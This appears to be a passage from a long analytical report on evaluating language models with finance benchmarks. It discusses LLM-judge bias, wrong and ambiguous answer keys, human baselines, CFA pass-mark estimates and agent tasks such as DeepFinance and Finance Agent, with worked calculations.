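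For JFinBench, Sugiura and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge, then had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, mark the answers again. The scores matched closely. GPT-5.1 might have favoured the style of GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leading models, because both come from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a rival company and is unlikely to share that bias, so the close match makes it less likely that the bias affected the scores. Both judges could still share other biases, such as one towards long answers, so their agreement doesn't show that a tax accountant would give the same marks.

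Most of JFinBench leaves the judge little discretion. Software reads the chosen option in the 193 multiple-choice items and uses the judge only when the format is unclear. On short answers, the judge decides whether two expressions mean the same thing, so it accepts "18 months" where the answer key has "1 year 6 months". It checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by a wrong method still passes.

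A biased judge could distort scores most on the 23 essays, all of which are in the 40-item tax exam. If the judge gave each essay 5 points too many out of 100, a model's tax score would rise by 2.9 points, but its overall score would rise by only 0.5. If the judge did this for Claude Fable 5 but not for GPT-6 Astra, the error could account for half of Fable 5's 5.7-point lead in tax.

Sugiura and colleagues also looked for marking mistakes among the answers that scored below half marks. GPT-5.1 sorted these answers by cause, with one category for those that agreed with the key but had been marked wrong. One of the researchers sorted 30 of them by hand, five from each category, and chose the same category as the model for 26. This check can find only answers that the judge marked too harshly, because the low-scoring answers don't include wrong answers that the judge accepted.

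## Wrong answer keys and unstated conventions

Mistakes in answer keys are common in finance benchmarks, and they can cause a model's right answer to be marked wrong. When Tang and colleagues built FinanceReasoning, they reviewed 1,330 questions from four older sets and changed 208 of them (15.6%).

### What the audit found

In 95 cases the key had the wrong answer. The other 113 questions were unclear, or left out something the model needed.

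| Set | Questions | Wrong answer | Unclear question | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA (from FinQA) | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.2% |
| CodeTAT-QA (from TAT-QA) | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.7% |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.9% |
| FinanceMath, validation set | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.0% |
| **Total** | **1,330** | **95** | **113** | **15.6%** |

About 7% of the answers in each of the three larger sets were wrong. FinanceMath had the highest total because so many of its questions were unclear.

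One of the wrong answers was in FinCode. An investor pays 89.4535 for a five-year bond with a 6% annual coupon, interest rates fall to 8.5%, and she sells after four years. The old key put her yield at 3.77% a year. That can't be right, because the coupons alone bring in 6.7% of the purchase price each year, and she sells the bond for more than she paid. The program behind the key calculated the coupon from the purchase price instead of the face value of 100, and it left out most of the coupons. (In the form that Tang and colleagues print, it doesn't even return 3.77%, but 1.99%.) The corrected key reinvests each coupon at 8.5%:

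sale price = 106 / 1.085 = 97.70

coupons with interest = 6 × (1 + 1.085 + 1.085² + 1.085³) = 27.24

yield = ((97.70 + 27.24) / 89.4535)^(1/4) − 1 = 8.71%

Unclear questions are harder to repair. One in CodeFinQA asked for the long-term debt due in 2006, but the table starts in 2007. The answer key was 9.562, which is the percentage of the company's total obligations due in 2011. Tang and colleagues changed the year to 2011 and asked for a percentage, but the new version still doesn't specify a percentage of what. It also asks about the position at the end of 2011, while the table shows the debt at the end of 2006.

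Errors like these can last for years because researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced some wrong answers in current benchmarks to keys copied unchanged from older datasets. CodeFinQA also reuses older questions, which date from 2021 and were adapted for the 2024 collection BizBench before the 2025 audit.

A benchmark's own quality check may miss most of the errors in its answer key. Zhao and colleagues had three evaluators rate 200 FinanceMath questions, and 98.0% of the final answers averaged at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, but the audit found wrong answers in 7.5% of the validation set. The two checks may have covered different questions, which could explain some of the gap, but the method probably matters too. Evaluators rating an answer can approve it because it looks plausible, and miss an error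 they would have found by solving the problem themselves.

### What the audit did to the scores

Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 before and after the revision. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers. It leaves out FinCode because no whole number of correct answers out of 47 gives V3's reported score after the audit, 87.72%.

| Set | Questions changed | V3 before | V3 after | R1 before | R1 after |
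|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 113 | 491 | 679 | 484 | 695 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 28 | 257 | 264 | 258 | 270 |
| FinanceMath | 60 | 117 | 119 | 142 | 167 |

On CodeFinQA, V3 had been ahead by 7 questions, but R1 finished ahead by 16. On FinanceMath, R1's lead grew from 25 questions (12.5 percentage points) to 48 (24 points).

The audit changed the marking rules at the same time as the questions, so R1's gains can't be attributed to corrected answer keys alone. On CodeFinQA, V3 gained 188 correct answers and R1 gained 211, but only 113 questions were changed. The new instructions on format probably account for much of the rest. FinanceMath's old marking rule already ignored units, which would explain why V3 gained only two correct answers on it.

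R1's larger lead on FinanceMath also has more than one possible cause. Only 15 questions there got new answers, so corrected keys can explain at most 15 of the 25 that R1 gained. The rest must come from rewording or stricter marking. V3's net gain was two questions, but it could have gained 12 from the repairs and lost 10 to the tighter tolerance.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, reports a similar effect. Correcting the labels on one set of images turned 26% of the best model's errors into correct answers, but it also turned 13% of its correct answers into errors because they had matched wrong labels. The model's score rose by only one point.

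Tang and colleagues report two scores for each model, but both the questions and the marking rules changed between them. They could have separated the effects of these changes by marking the old and new questions under both the old and new rules.

### Questions with more than one right answer

A correct answer can be marked wrong even when the key is also correct, as with the hedge-fund question in FinanceReasoning. The fund starts with $120 million and has $158.76 million after a 35% return and the management fee, a profit of $38.76 million. It then charges a 20% incentive fee, and the question gives a 5% "hurdle rate before incentive fee collection starts".

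The key charges the fee only on the profit above the hurdle, which is $126 million:

38.76 − 0.20 × (158.76 − 126) = 32.21

But some funds charge the fee on the whole profit once they pass the hurdle:

38.76 − 0.20 × 38.76 = 31.01

Fund managers call the first arrangement a hard hurdle and the second a soft hurdle. The question's wording allows both, though "before incentive fee collection starts" arguably fits a soft hurdle better. The choice makes a $1.2 million difference to the investors. A note in the function behind the question specifies that the fee applies to returns over the hurdle, but the test doesn't show that note to the model.

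The same difficulty arises when a question doesn't specify how often interest compounds. The put option priced earlier is worth 3.12 with continuous compounding and 3.24 with annual compounding. Students learn both methods. *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs) for Finance* (2015) multiplies the strike by e^(−*rT*), while *An elementary approach to the option pricing problem* (2015) divides it by 1 + *r* for each period. The discounted strikes, 95.12 and 95.24, differ by 0.12%, but subtraction magnifies the relative difference to about 4% in the option price, as in the earlier loan question.

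An unstated convention matters only if it moves the answer by more than the tolerance. FinanceReasoning has a put option question with an answer key of 5.46 that gives an interest rate of "2% per annum" without specifying the compounding. Annual compounding would change the price by about half a cent, and the model would still be marked correct. In the corrected bond question, a model that calculates the yield without assuming that the investor reinvests her coupons at 8.5% gets 8.73% instead of 8.71%. It would be marked wrong, because the error of 0.23% exceeds the 0.2% tolerance.

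Two of the R1 answers that Tang and colleagues present as errors also look defensible. One responds to a question about how much value a portfolio manager added by choosing securities.

| | Portfolio return | Benchmark return | Portfolio weight | Benchmark weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic shares | 25% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Bonds | 9% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| International shares | 15% | 18% | 20% | 30% |

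The answer key multiplies each difference in return by the portfolio weight, which gives 5.6%. R1 used the benchmark weights and got 4.0%. Analysts use both methods. The benchmark-weight method puts the remaining 1.6 points in a separate category because they depend on the manager's choice of both weights and securities.

The other question concerns an employee, Jane, whose company lets her buy its shares at a 15% discount. She "bought 200 shares at a purchase price of $40 per share" and sold them at $55, and all of the gain is taxable. The answer key gives $4,200, which is the gain if the discount comes off the $40 and she paid $34 per share. R1 answered $3,000 because it took $40 as the price she paid, which is at least as natural a reading.

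GPT-4o, writing programs, scored 83.2% on the hard questions, and 91.6% when it could look up functions in the library that Tang and colleagues had built. They attribute the gain to better financial knowledge. But GPT-4o had written many of the questions from those same functions, so looking one up can also reveal which convention the answer key follows. With the right function, R1 changed its answer on the portfolio question from 4.0% to 5.6%. GPT-4o may have gained some of its 20 additional correct answers in the same way.

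Whether a wrong answer counts as the model's mistake or the result of an unclear question also depends on the reviewer. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 wrong answers to FinQA questions and attributes 7 of them to the key or the question. It classifies most of the rest as logic errors, including one where the model gave a signed difference and the key gave only the size of the change. Tang and colleagues might have reworded that question instead.

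The obvious reading of a client's question is often not the one the client intends. *FinInteract* (2026) tests this with questions about company filings. Each question has two recorded answers, one for the reading a non-expert would assume and one for the reading the user intends. GPT-4o's answers matched the assumed reading 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1% of the time. A benchmark with only one answer per question would almost always use the assumed reading, so it would report a score about three times as high.

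### RiskReason's disputed answers

Yousefi and colleagues list the doubtful answers in their own key, which few benchmark builders do. One concerns the average true range, a measure of how much a price moves in a day. The true range is the day's high minus its low, or the distance from the previous close to the high or the low if either is larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a plain average over the period and got 50.27. The key, about 50.81, uses a method from the measure's inventor, Welles Wilder, which updates a running average each day:

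new average = ((*n* − 1) × old average + latest true range) / *n*

A plain average drops each day entirely after *n* days, while Wilder's keeps a shrinking share of it. The task doesn't specify which to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a real mistake on the same task by giving the range for a single day instead of an average.

Another task contains conflicting definitions of leverage, and the choice of definition can decide whether a bank has broken a rule. The bank in the earlier long task exceeded its leverage limit of 12 because its assets were 12.33 times its equity. Under another common definition, debt divided by equity, its leverage would be 11.33, which is within the limit. That task specifies assets over equity, so the ambiguity doesn't affect its answer key.

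Three more tasks leave a convention unstated: one on medians, one on annualised returns and one on a trading signal based on moving averages. For instance, a return of 1% a month is 12% a year by simple multiplication and 12.7% with compounding.

In three other tasks, the numbers in the answer key may be wrong. The most doubtful key is for a task that asks for 16 statistics used to decide how many past periods a forecasting model should include. None of the eleven models passed this task. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't calculate the statistics, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave figures that disagree with the key. Yousefi and colleagues say someone needs to recalculate the key independently before calling the model's figures wrong.

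One more task has a tolerance that needs checking, which brings the number of tasks in doubt to nine of 205, or 4.4%. Yousefi and colleagues left all the grades as they were, since a doubtful key doesn't make a model's answer right. If Claude failed all nine, leaving them out would raise its score from 90.2% to 94.4%. Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by five tasks, so the disputed answers could change which model comes first.

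### A ceiling below 100%

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. More generally, a model with true accuracy *a* on a set where a share *e* of the keys is wrong will score about

*a* × (1 − *e*)

provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the key. The next table shows what this means when *e* is 5%.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of reported errors that are really correct answers |
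|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Wrong answer keys hardly matter for a weak model, because nearly all of its reported errors are real. But when a model has 98% accuracy, most of its reported errors come from faults in the key, so studying them to find the model's weaknesses would mainly reveal problems with the benchmark.

Errors in an answer key can cap scores in a way that looks like a limit on the models. The old CodeTAT-QA had wrong keys for 19 of its 288 questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would have scored about 93.4%. V3 and R1 both scored just over 89%, so correct answers could not have closed most of the gap between their scores and 100%.

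Wrong answer keys can also change the order of leading models when their scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) raises this concern about a language benchmark where the best systems score within a point of each other and a few percent of the labels are wrong. The order is more stable across a wide range of models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of 103 models before and after correction, where 1 means an identical order.

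A score higher than a model could get by answering every question correctly is a warning sign. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents are wrong, so a model that labeled every document correctly would score about 89.5%. One model scored 98.8%, so it must have reproduced most of the wrong labels, which it could have learned from training pages with the same errors. On a finance benchmark, a score like that would suggest that the model had been exposed to the answer key.

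Claude Fable 5 got full marks on 155 questions from three of the 2026 Japanese exams, all held after its training data ends. This suggests that the answer keys to those exams are right, unless the model made exactly the same mistakes as the examiners.

### Using models to find bad keys

Checking every answer key by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use models' answers to find suspicious ones. Land used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, to find keys that don't fit the pattern of the models' answers. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others.

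Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, took a simpler approach to a set of 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Several models answered all the questions, another model marked their answers, and a person reviewed every answer marked wrong. Spörer then revised 67 answers in the key because they were incomplete and 15 because they made claims the annual report didn't support, together about 2.8% of the set.

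A review of only the items that models failed can't find a wrong key that all the models agreed with. It also favours the models that took part, because a correction often turns one of their wrong answers into a right one, while they never lose an undeserved mark. Checking a random sample of items avoids both problems. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a benchmark on finding evidence in financial reports, two experts checked about 10% of the items in each task, whether or not a model had failed them. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, and no model's score on the checked items changed by more than 1.4 points.

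Spörer's corrected key still includes a doubtful answer. One question asks for Unilever's business segments in its 2021 annual report. In accounting, segments are the parts of a company whose results it reports separately, and Unilever had three: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment, and Home Care. The key instead lists five areas where the company planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. Eighteen of the twenty models were marked wrong on this question.

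## Comparing models with people and with exam pass marks

A score of 61% means little until you know how hard the questions are. Researchers often give the same questions to people and report the result as a human baseline. If the questions come from a professional exam, they can also compare the model's score with the pass mark. Neither comparison is very reliable, because a human baseline can change by 20 points depending on what participants are allowed to look up, and the pass marks that researchers use for the CFA exams are unofficial estimates.

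### Four people and fifty questions

Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-4o's score of 60.9% on FinanceMath with 92% for human experts. The experts were two CFA charterholders, who answered 50 questions chosen at random from the validation set. Two non-experts answered the same questions. All four had three hours, or about 3.6 minutes a question, to work without textbooks or the internet. They could then use both to correct their errors.

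| | From memory | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 76% | 94% |
| Expert 2 | 70% | 90% |
| Non-expert 1 | 54% | 86% |
| Non-expert 2 | 62% | 82% |

GPT-4o also answered from memory and had no chance to correct its answers. Comparing it with the experts' first average, 73%, is fairer and cuts the gap from 31 points to 12. When GPT-4o wrote programs, it scored 67.0%, 6 points below that average. Even these gaps are rough, because the models answered a different set of 1,000 questions and each person answered only 50. The first expert's 76%, for example, has a Wilson interval of 63% to 86%.

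Books and the web made more difference than the qualification. They added 19 points to the experts' average and 26 to the non-experts', which rose from 58% to 84%. The experts led the non-experts by 15 points from memory and by 8 after correction.

The second stage also helped the participants because their task was to correct errors, so they presumably knew which answers were wrong, and their scores could only rise. Accountants at work aren't told which of their answers are wrong. Together, the four people fixed 45 of their 69 errors. If GPT-4o had fixed the same share of its own errors, it would have scored about 86%.

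The 92% may also be close to the highest score possible with correct answers. The 50 questions came from the validation set in which Tang and colleagues found 7.5% of the listed answers wrong, so a person who solved all 50 correctly would score about 92.5%.

### Twelve accountants and four month-end closes

A much less flattering human baseline appeared in October 2026. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor, which sells expert-made data and evaluations to AI developers. Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants (CPAs), who are licensed US accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four simplified tasks from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Mercor's bookkeeping benchmark. Each task was a month-end close, which means bringing a company's books up to date for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers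 in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models scored perfectly on their own, so people could not improve on their results. The models' lead over accountants is recent. GPT-4o scored close to zero on these tasks, OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants.

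The 49-fold cost gap combines a difference in accuracy with a difference in cost per attempt. The calculation uses the median US accountant's wage and divides cost by the number of rubric criteria met, so a low score makes an accountant look more expensive. The accountants' lower accuracy accounts for a factor of roughly 2.7 (100/37), and the lower cost of Claude's attempts accounts for the remaining factor of about 18.

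Much of the accountants' low average comes from how Mercor built the tasks. Mercor originally aimed to defeat AI models, so the task writers added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and compounded on one another. Suppose a company pays $12,000 on 1 March for a year's insurance. Only $1,000 is an expense for March, and the other $11,000 is an asset, used up over the next 11 months. An accountant who overlooks this gets March's expenses, profit, prepaid insurance and total assets wrong. One oversight could therefore lead to a very low score.

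The task authors predicted an average of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, and by that standard they scored 7 percentage points above the prediction. But someone with five and a half years' experience and a licence might well count as mid-level, in which case the participants scored 18 points below the prediction.

The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the company. An accountant who has closed the same client's books for two years knows which supplier always invoices late. Claude had no such knowledge either, but accountants normally rely on it, so lacking it probably hurt the people more. Barton adds that the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out client communication and asking the right questions.

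Claude's perfect score also comes from only four tasks, repeated for a total of 20 attempts. The model solves those four reliably, but the Wilson interval for four successes out of four extends down to 51%, so its accuracy on other closes could be much lower.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. The company says it hired 30,000 contractors in a year, and their work includes teaching AI systems the tasks they are expert in (Fortune, 2026). Barton argues that benchmarks should move on to work that used to be impossible or too expensive, and notes that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor would benefit from demand for such tasks. This is no reason to dismiss the scores, and Barton is open about the study's limits, but a repeat by a group without a commercial interest would be more useful than a larger study by Mercor.

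In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long finance tasks, human experts followed instructions better than the AI agents and built spreadsheets with correctly linked formulas that a reviewer could check. Their weak point was judgement. Some forecast a cost as a flat percentage of sales without justifying it, or used a short historical average despite a visible trend. This is nearly the reverse of Barton's account, in which models excel at detail and people keep the advantage in less structured work. *FrontierFinance* came out about six months earlier and asked for working financial models instead of a table of results, so either the newer AI or the different tasks could explain the contrast.

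A third design uses expert graders instead of an answer key. For OpenAI's GDPval, a test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, experts graded finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came within a few percentage points of parity with human professionals. Blind grading suits reports and presentations, which can have several good answers, but a grader who prefers the more polished of two spreadsheets may overlook a wrong figure in it. The published part of GDPval contains only five tasks for accountants and auditors.

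In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent, and offer a checklist for reporting them. The finance examples support their case. Experts scored 92% on one test and 37% on another, but the tests also differed in who took them, what help was available and how answers were marked. A reader who knew only the scores could easily conclude that the second test was far harder.

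### Pass marks borrowed from internet forums

Exam pass marks seem to avoid these problems because somebody else has already decided what counts as good enough. But CFA Institute, which runs the CFA exams, doesn't publish the percentage a candidate needs, so researchers use estimates. Patel and colleagues applied these rules to their mock exams:

- Level I: at least 60% in every topic and 70% overall
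- Level II: at least 50% in every topic and 60% overall
- Level III: an average of at least 63% across the multiple-choice and written halves

Yao and colleagues point out that the rules for the first two levels come from an earlier study, which based them on online forum discussions. The 63% is an estimate from 300Hours, an exam-preparation website.

The official CFA pass rule sets no minimum score for individual topics. According to CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results*, the overall result decides whether a candidate passes, so a strong topic can make up for a weak one, although ethics may lead to an adjustment when a candidate is close to the pass mark. CFA Institute converts the number of correct answers to a scale, which for Level I runs from 1,000 to 1,900, with a pass at 1,600. The conversion allows for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, so the percentage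 of correct answers needed to pass can vary slightly.

The next table shows the results when Patel and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step. The last column gives the score on each model's weakest topic in the multiple-choice half of Level III.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III | Weakest Level III topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 86.2% | 33% |
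| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 79.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 73.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 67.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 42% |

All six reasoning models, the top six in the table, passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro's best result was 97.6%, without the step-by-step instruction. The paper's abstract gives this as a Level II score, but the results table lists it under Level I. The model scored 93.2% on Level II.

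At Levels I and II, the six models are so far above the estimated pass marks that a different estimate would hardly matter. At Level III, whether a model passes can depend on the rule used. Yao and colleagues also require at least 50% in every topic there. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 would all fail this rule because they scored below 50% in performance measurement, while the older GPT-4o would just pass. That topic has only 12 questions, and the written answers might have raised the topic scores. Under the official rule, one weak topic wouldn't stop any of the four from passing.

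A pass can also depend on which mock exam the model takes. In a 2024 study, GPT-4o averaged 54.8% on Level III, below the 63% threshold. A year later, Patel and colleagues scored it at 67.8%. They attribute the difference to newer mock exams and a later version of the model.

### What a pass implies about a person and about a model

Patel and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have more expertise than a junior or mid-level financial analyst needs. Yao and colleagues similarly match exam levels to jobs, with Level I corresponding to jobs such as investment banking analyst, Level II to equity research analyst and Level III to portfolio manager.

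It is reasonable to infer from a human candidate's good exam result that they can do the job, even though the exam tests only a sample of the material. CFA Institute lists a lucky choice of topics among the things that can raise a candidate's score. But someone who does well on the sample has usually studied the rest, and can also do many things that exams don't test, such as noticing that a page is missing from a file or phoning a client to ask which of two figures is right.

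The CFA qualification also requires more than exams. InvestmentNews' *AI models pass CFA Level III exam in minutes* lists 4,000 hours of work experience, two references and practical skills training. According to CFA Institute's *Where theory meets practice*, an exam result indicates professional competence only if a chain of evidence connects the exam to the job. That evidence comes from the work of human professionals. A model that answers the sampled questions may lack the untested abilities, so the same pass supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person.

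Results on actual tasks give some support to this argument. Claude Opus 4.1 passed all three CFA levels in 2025. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, performed best when Handshake AI, an AI evaluation company, tested models on junior investment banking work. It met the required standard on only about 11% of the tasks, according to 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. The same model scored 100% on Mercor's month-end tasks, so even success at one kind of office work is weak evidence of success at another.

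Defenders of exam results can reply that these are serious tests. CFA charterholders write the questions, and CFA Institute bases the curriculum on surveys and discussions with working investment professionals. More than 250 professionals take part in the annual review. Each of the first two levels covers ten topics, far more than four month-end closes do. The timing of the objection is also suspicious, because researchers treated models' earlier failures on these exams as evidence of weakness, and it would be inconsistent to ignore the passes.

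A little arithmetic supports the reply, but only up to a point. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a model could do a junior analyst's job, and a 50% chance that it will pass the exam. If a failure would lower your estimate to 5%, a pass has to raise it to 55%, because the two possible results must average out to what you believed beforehand:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%

But if you were 90% sure that the model would pass, a pass raises your estimate only to about 33%. The early passes were therefore much more informative than later ones. *APEX-Accounting* says that models passed the accounting profession's certification exams long ago, and cites GPT-4's 2023 results. An employer learns very little from another pass in 2026, though a failure would be a serious warning.

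The Mercor study's results for people complicate the argument. All 12 accountants were licensed, so they had passed the CPA exam, and they had years of experience, but they averaged 37%. Either the link between exams and practical work is weaker for people than the argument requires, or Mercor's tasks are a poor measure of what accountants can do, and both explanations may be partly right. Either way, a low score on a practical test can't discredit a model's exam pass unless qualified people do better on the same test.

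The dispute also affects the value of the exam for people. CFA Institute's *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025) argues that such exams test baseline competence, and that good analysts must also apply their knowledge in changing markets. A reader commenting as M Faraday objected that this defends analysts but not the exam, because the exam doesn't test the skills that supposedly set them apart. Christopher Wiese, the institute's managing director for education, replied that the qualification also requires work experience, references and an annual commitment to a code of ethics. He thus defended the qualification as a whole but more or less conceded Faraday's point about the exam.

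In *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, Kanokogi (2026), who passed all three levels after starting out as an IT engineer at an asset manager, says that doing so provided a foundation but didn't make for a good analyst. Judgement came later, from painful mistakes and from working with great investors. On this view, the curriculum is the profession's attempt to write down what its members need to know, and AI has now mastered the part they managed to write down. That leaves knowing where to look and what to doubt, for example when a company's managers make a claim an experienced analyst would question.

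The claim that AI has mastered everything that is written down is too strong for the models in the study that Kanokogi cites. GPT-5 got most of the multiple-choice questions on performance measurement wrong, although the topic is in the written curriculum. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed nearly half of the Level II questions on ethics, for which CFA Institute publishes detailed standards. Newer models may have closed these gaps, but a pass wouldn't show that, because these three models passed despite them.

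## Tests that give the model files and tools

An exam question usually contains the facts the model needs. In an agent test, the model gets a short request with a folder of files, access to the web, or both. It has to find the figures, choose between conflicting sources, calculate, and produce a document such as a workbook. It works through a harness, the software that opens files for it, runs its searches and code, and returns the results.

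### One acquisition, from the request to the offer

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 such tasks, drawn from private equity and investment banking work, which take a professional an average of 27.1 hours each. In one, an investment firm is considering buying a company, Corliss, and the firm's investment committee meets that afternoon. The selling side wants $50.50 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts go into production. The model has to work out what that deal would cost and recommend a price. It gets 18 files, including a ledger, contracts, the share register, four emails and an export of the team's chat.

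The model must first work out what Corliss earned in 2025. This requires correcting the ledger against other records, such as emails about warranty costs and an invoice. In the reference solution, EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is $7.18 million.

The model then has to decide which earnings will last. The buyer's pricing rules exclude Quarrie if its chance of success is below 80%. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own field trial, with a 90% chance:

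0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%

Quarrie therefore adds nothing. A model that assessed each part separately would get 85.5% and might wrongly include Quarrie. Other adjustments bring sustainable EBITDA to $7.52 million.

Similar companies are worth 8.735 times their EBITDA. After subtracting debt and a small adjustment for working capital, the shares are worth, in millions of dollars,

7.52 × 8.735 − 11.3 − 0.5 ≈ 53.9

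This is the most the buyer may pay. A colleague named Owen put the figure at 56, but the model is supposed to rely on the calculation.

The price must also be high enough for one group of shareholders to receive $18.5 million in cash at completion. Their share of the money depends on the completion date, which the buyer can choose. If the deal completes on 1 April 2026, after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, a price of $50.803 million is enough. If the buyer could not choose the date, it would need to pay $52.058 million.

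Declan's structure would need $50.603 million at completion, slightly more than he asked for. Adding the expected Quarrie payment gives

50.603 + 0.7695 × 3 = 52.911

The reference solution is a nine-sheet workbook that recommends $50.803 million in cash, with no Quarrie payment and completion in April. Graders check the model's version against 136 criteria.

### Correct calculations from the wrong inputs

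Suppose a model used the $7.18 million that Corliss earned in 2025 instead of the sustainable $7.52 million. Even if it did every later step correctly, it would value the shares at $50.9 million instead of $53.9 million. Declan's deal and an all-cash purchase without the April date would then both appear to exceed the buyer's limit, so the committee would have a different view of which deals it could accept.

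Hahn and colleagues found that models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, models started from the wrong earnings subtotal but otherwise correctly calculated how much a company could borrow. In a task on drug royalties, they correctly applied the payment caps and milestone rules to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel. Self-contained questions don't test for this weakness, because the question writer has already chosen the inputs.

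Models also found important facts but didn't use them. In an acquisition task whose figures match Corliss, changing the completion date would have saved $1.25 million. Frontier models missed this saving in every attempt, although in several they noted that the buyer could choose the date.

The best of 22 configurations, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 54.3% and 54.8%. With only 21 tasks, Astra's confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 66.2%, and the differences among the four models aren't statistically significant. Sol cost $1.17 per task and Astra $6.73, so Sol may be better value.

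Astra's score of 57.6% reflects the marks it earned on the grading criteria, not the share of tasks it completed. The criteria cover the sources and assumptions as well as the results, so a model can earn many marks and still recommend the wrong price. One wrong input can also make a model fail dozens of criteria, so Hahn and colleagues warn against counting failed criteria as separate mistakes.

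### Why the leading models are so close on Finance Agent

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) introduced a test of research on American company filings. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, funded the work. The first version had 537 questions, and more than half were fairly simple retrieval or arithmetic, such as finding Salesforce's revenue for one quarter. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score weighted by category, at 46.8%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly ahead when every question counted equally, by 52.0% to 51.4%.

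Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) replaced much of the simple retrieval with harder work. It has 927 questions, of which 450 form the private test set. Its nine categories are:

- general qualitative analysis
- general quantitative analysis
- market analysis
- comparables (valuing a company against similar ones)
- precedents (prices paid in past takeovers)
- adjustments to reported profit
- earnings analysis
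- disclosure analysis
- financial modelling

Models can search the web and company filings, read pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. Three model judges mark each answer against weighted checks. Failing any "dealbreaker" check reduces the question's score to zero. Otherwise the answer gets partial credit.

In one published example, the model had to determine whether Centene, an American health insurer, owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on care, usually 80% or 85%. Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, and the checks required the model to answer that it owed nothing in either year.

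The model replied that Centene as a whole was above the minimum, but that the rule applies to individual plans in individual states, and some of those plans did owe rebates. It cited a news report of $87.5 million in rebates from a Centene subsidiary in Missouri in 2025. The judges gave the answer 60%, so if the news report is right, the model lost marks for being more accurate than the answer key.

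On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The model in 20th place scored 62.93%, about 6.5 points behind the leader. If version 2.1 still uses 450 test questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points, so the differences between most neighbouring places are weak evidence of which model is better.

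The next table compares some of these scores with the same models' results on DeepFinance.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7% | 41.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | 29.8% |
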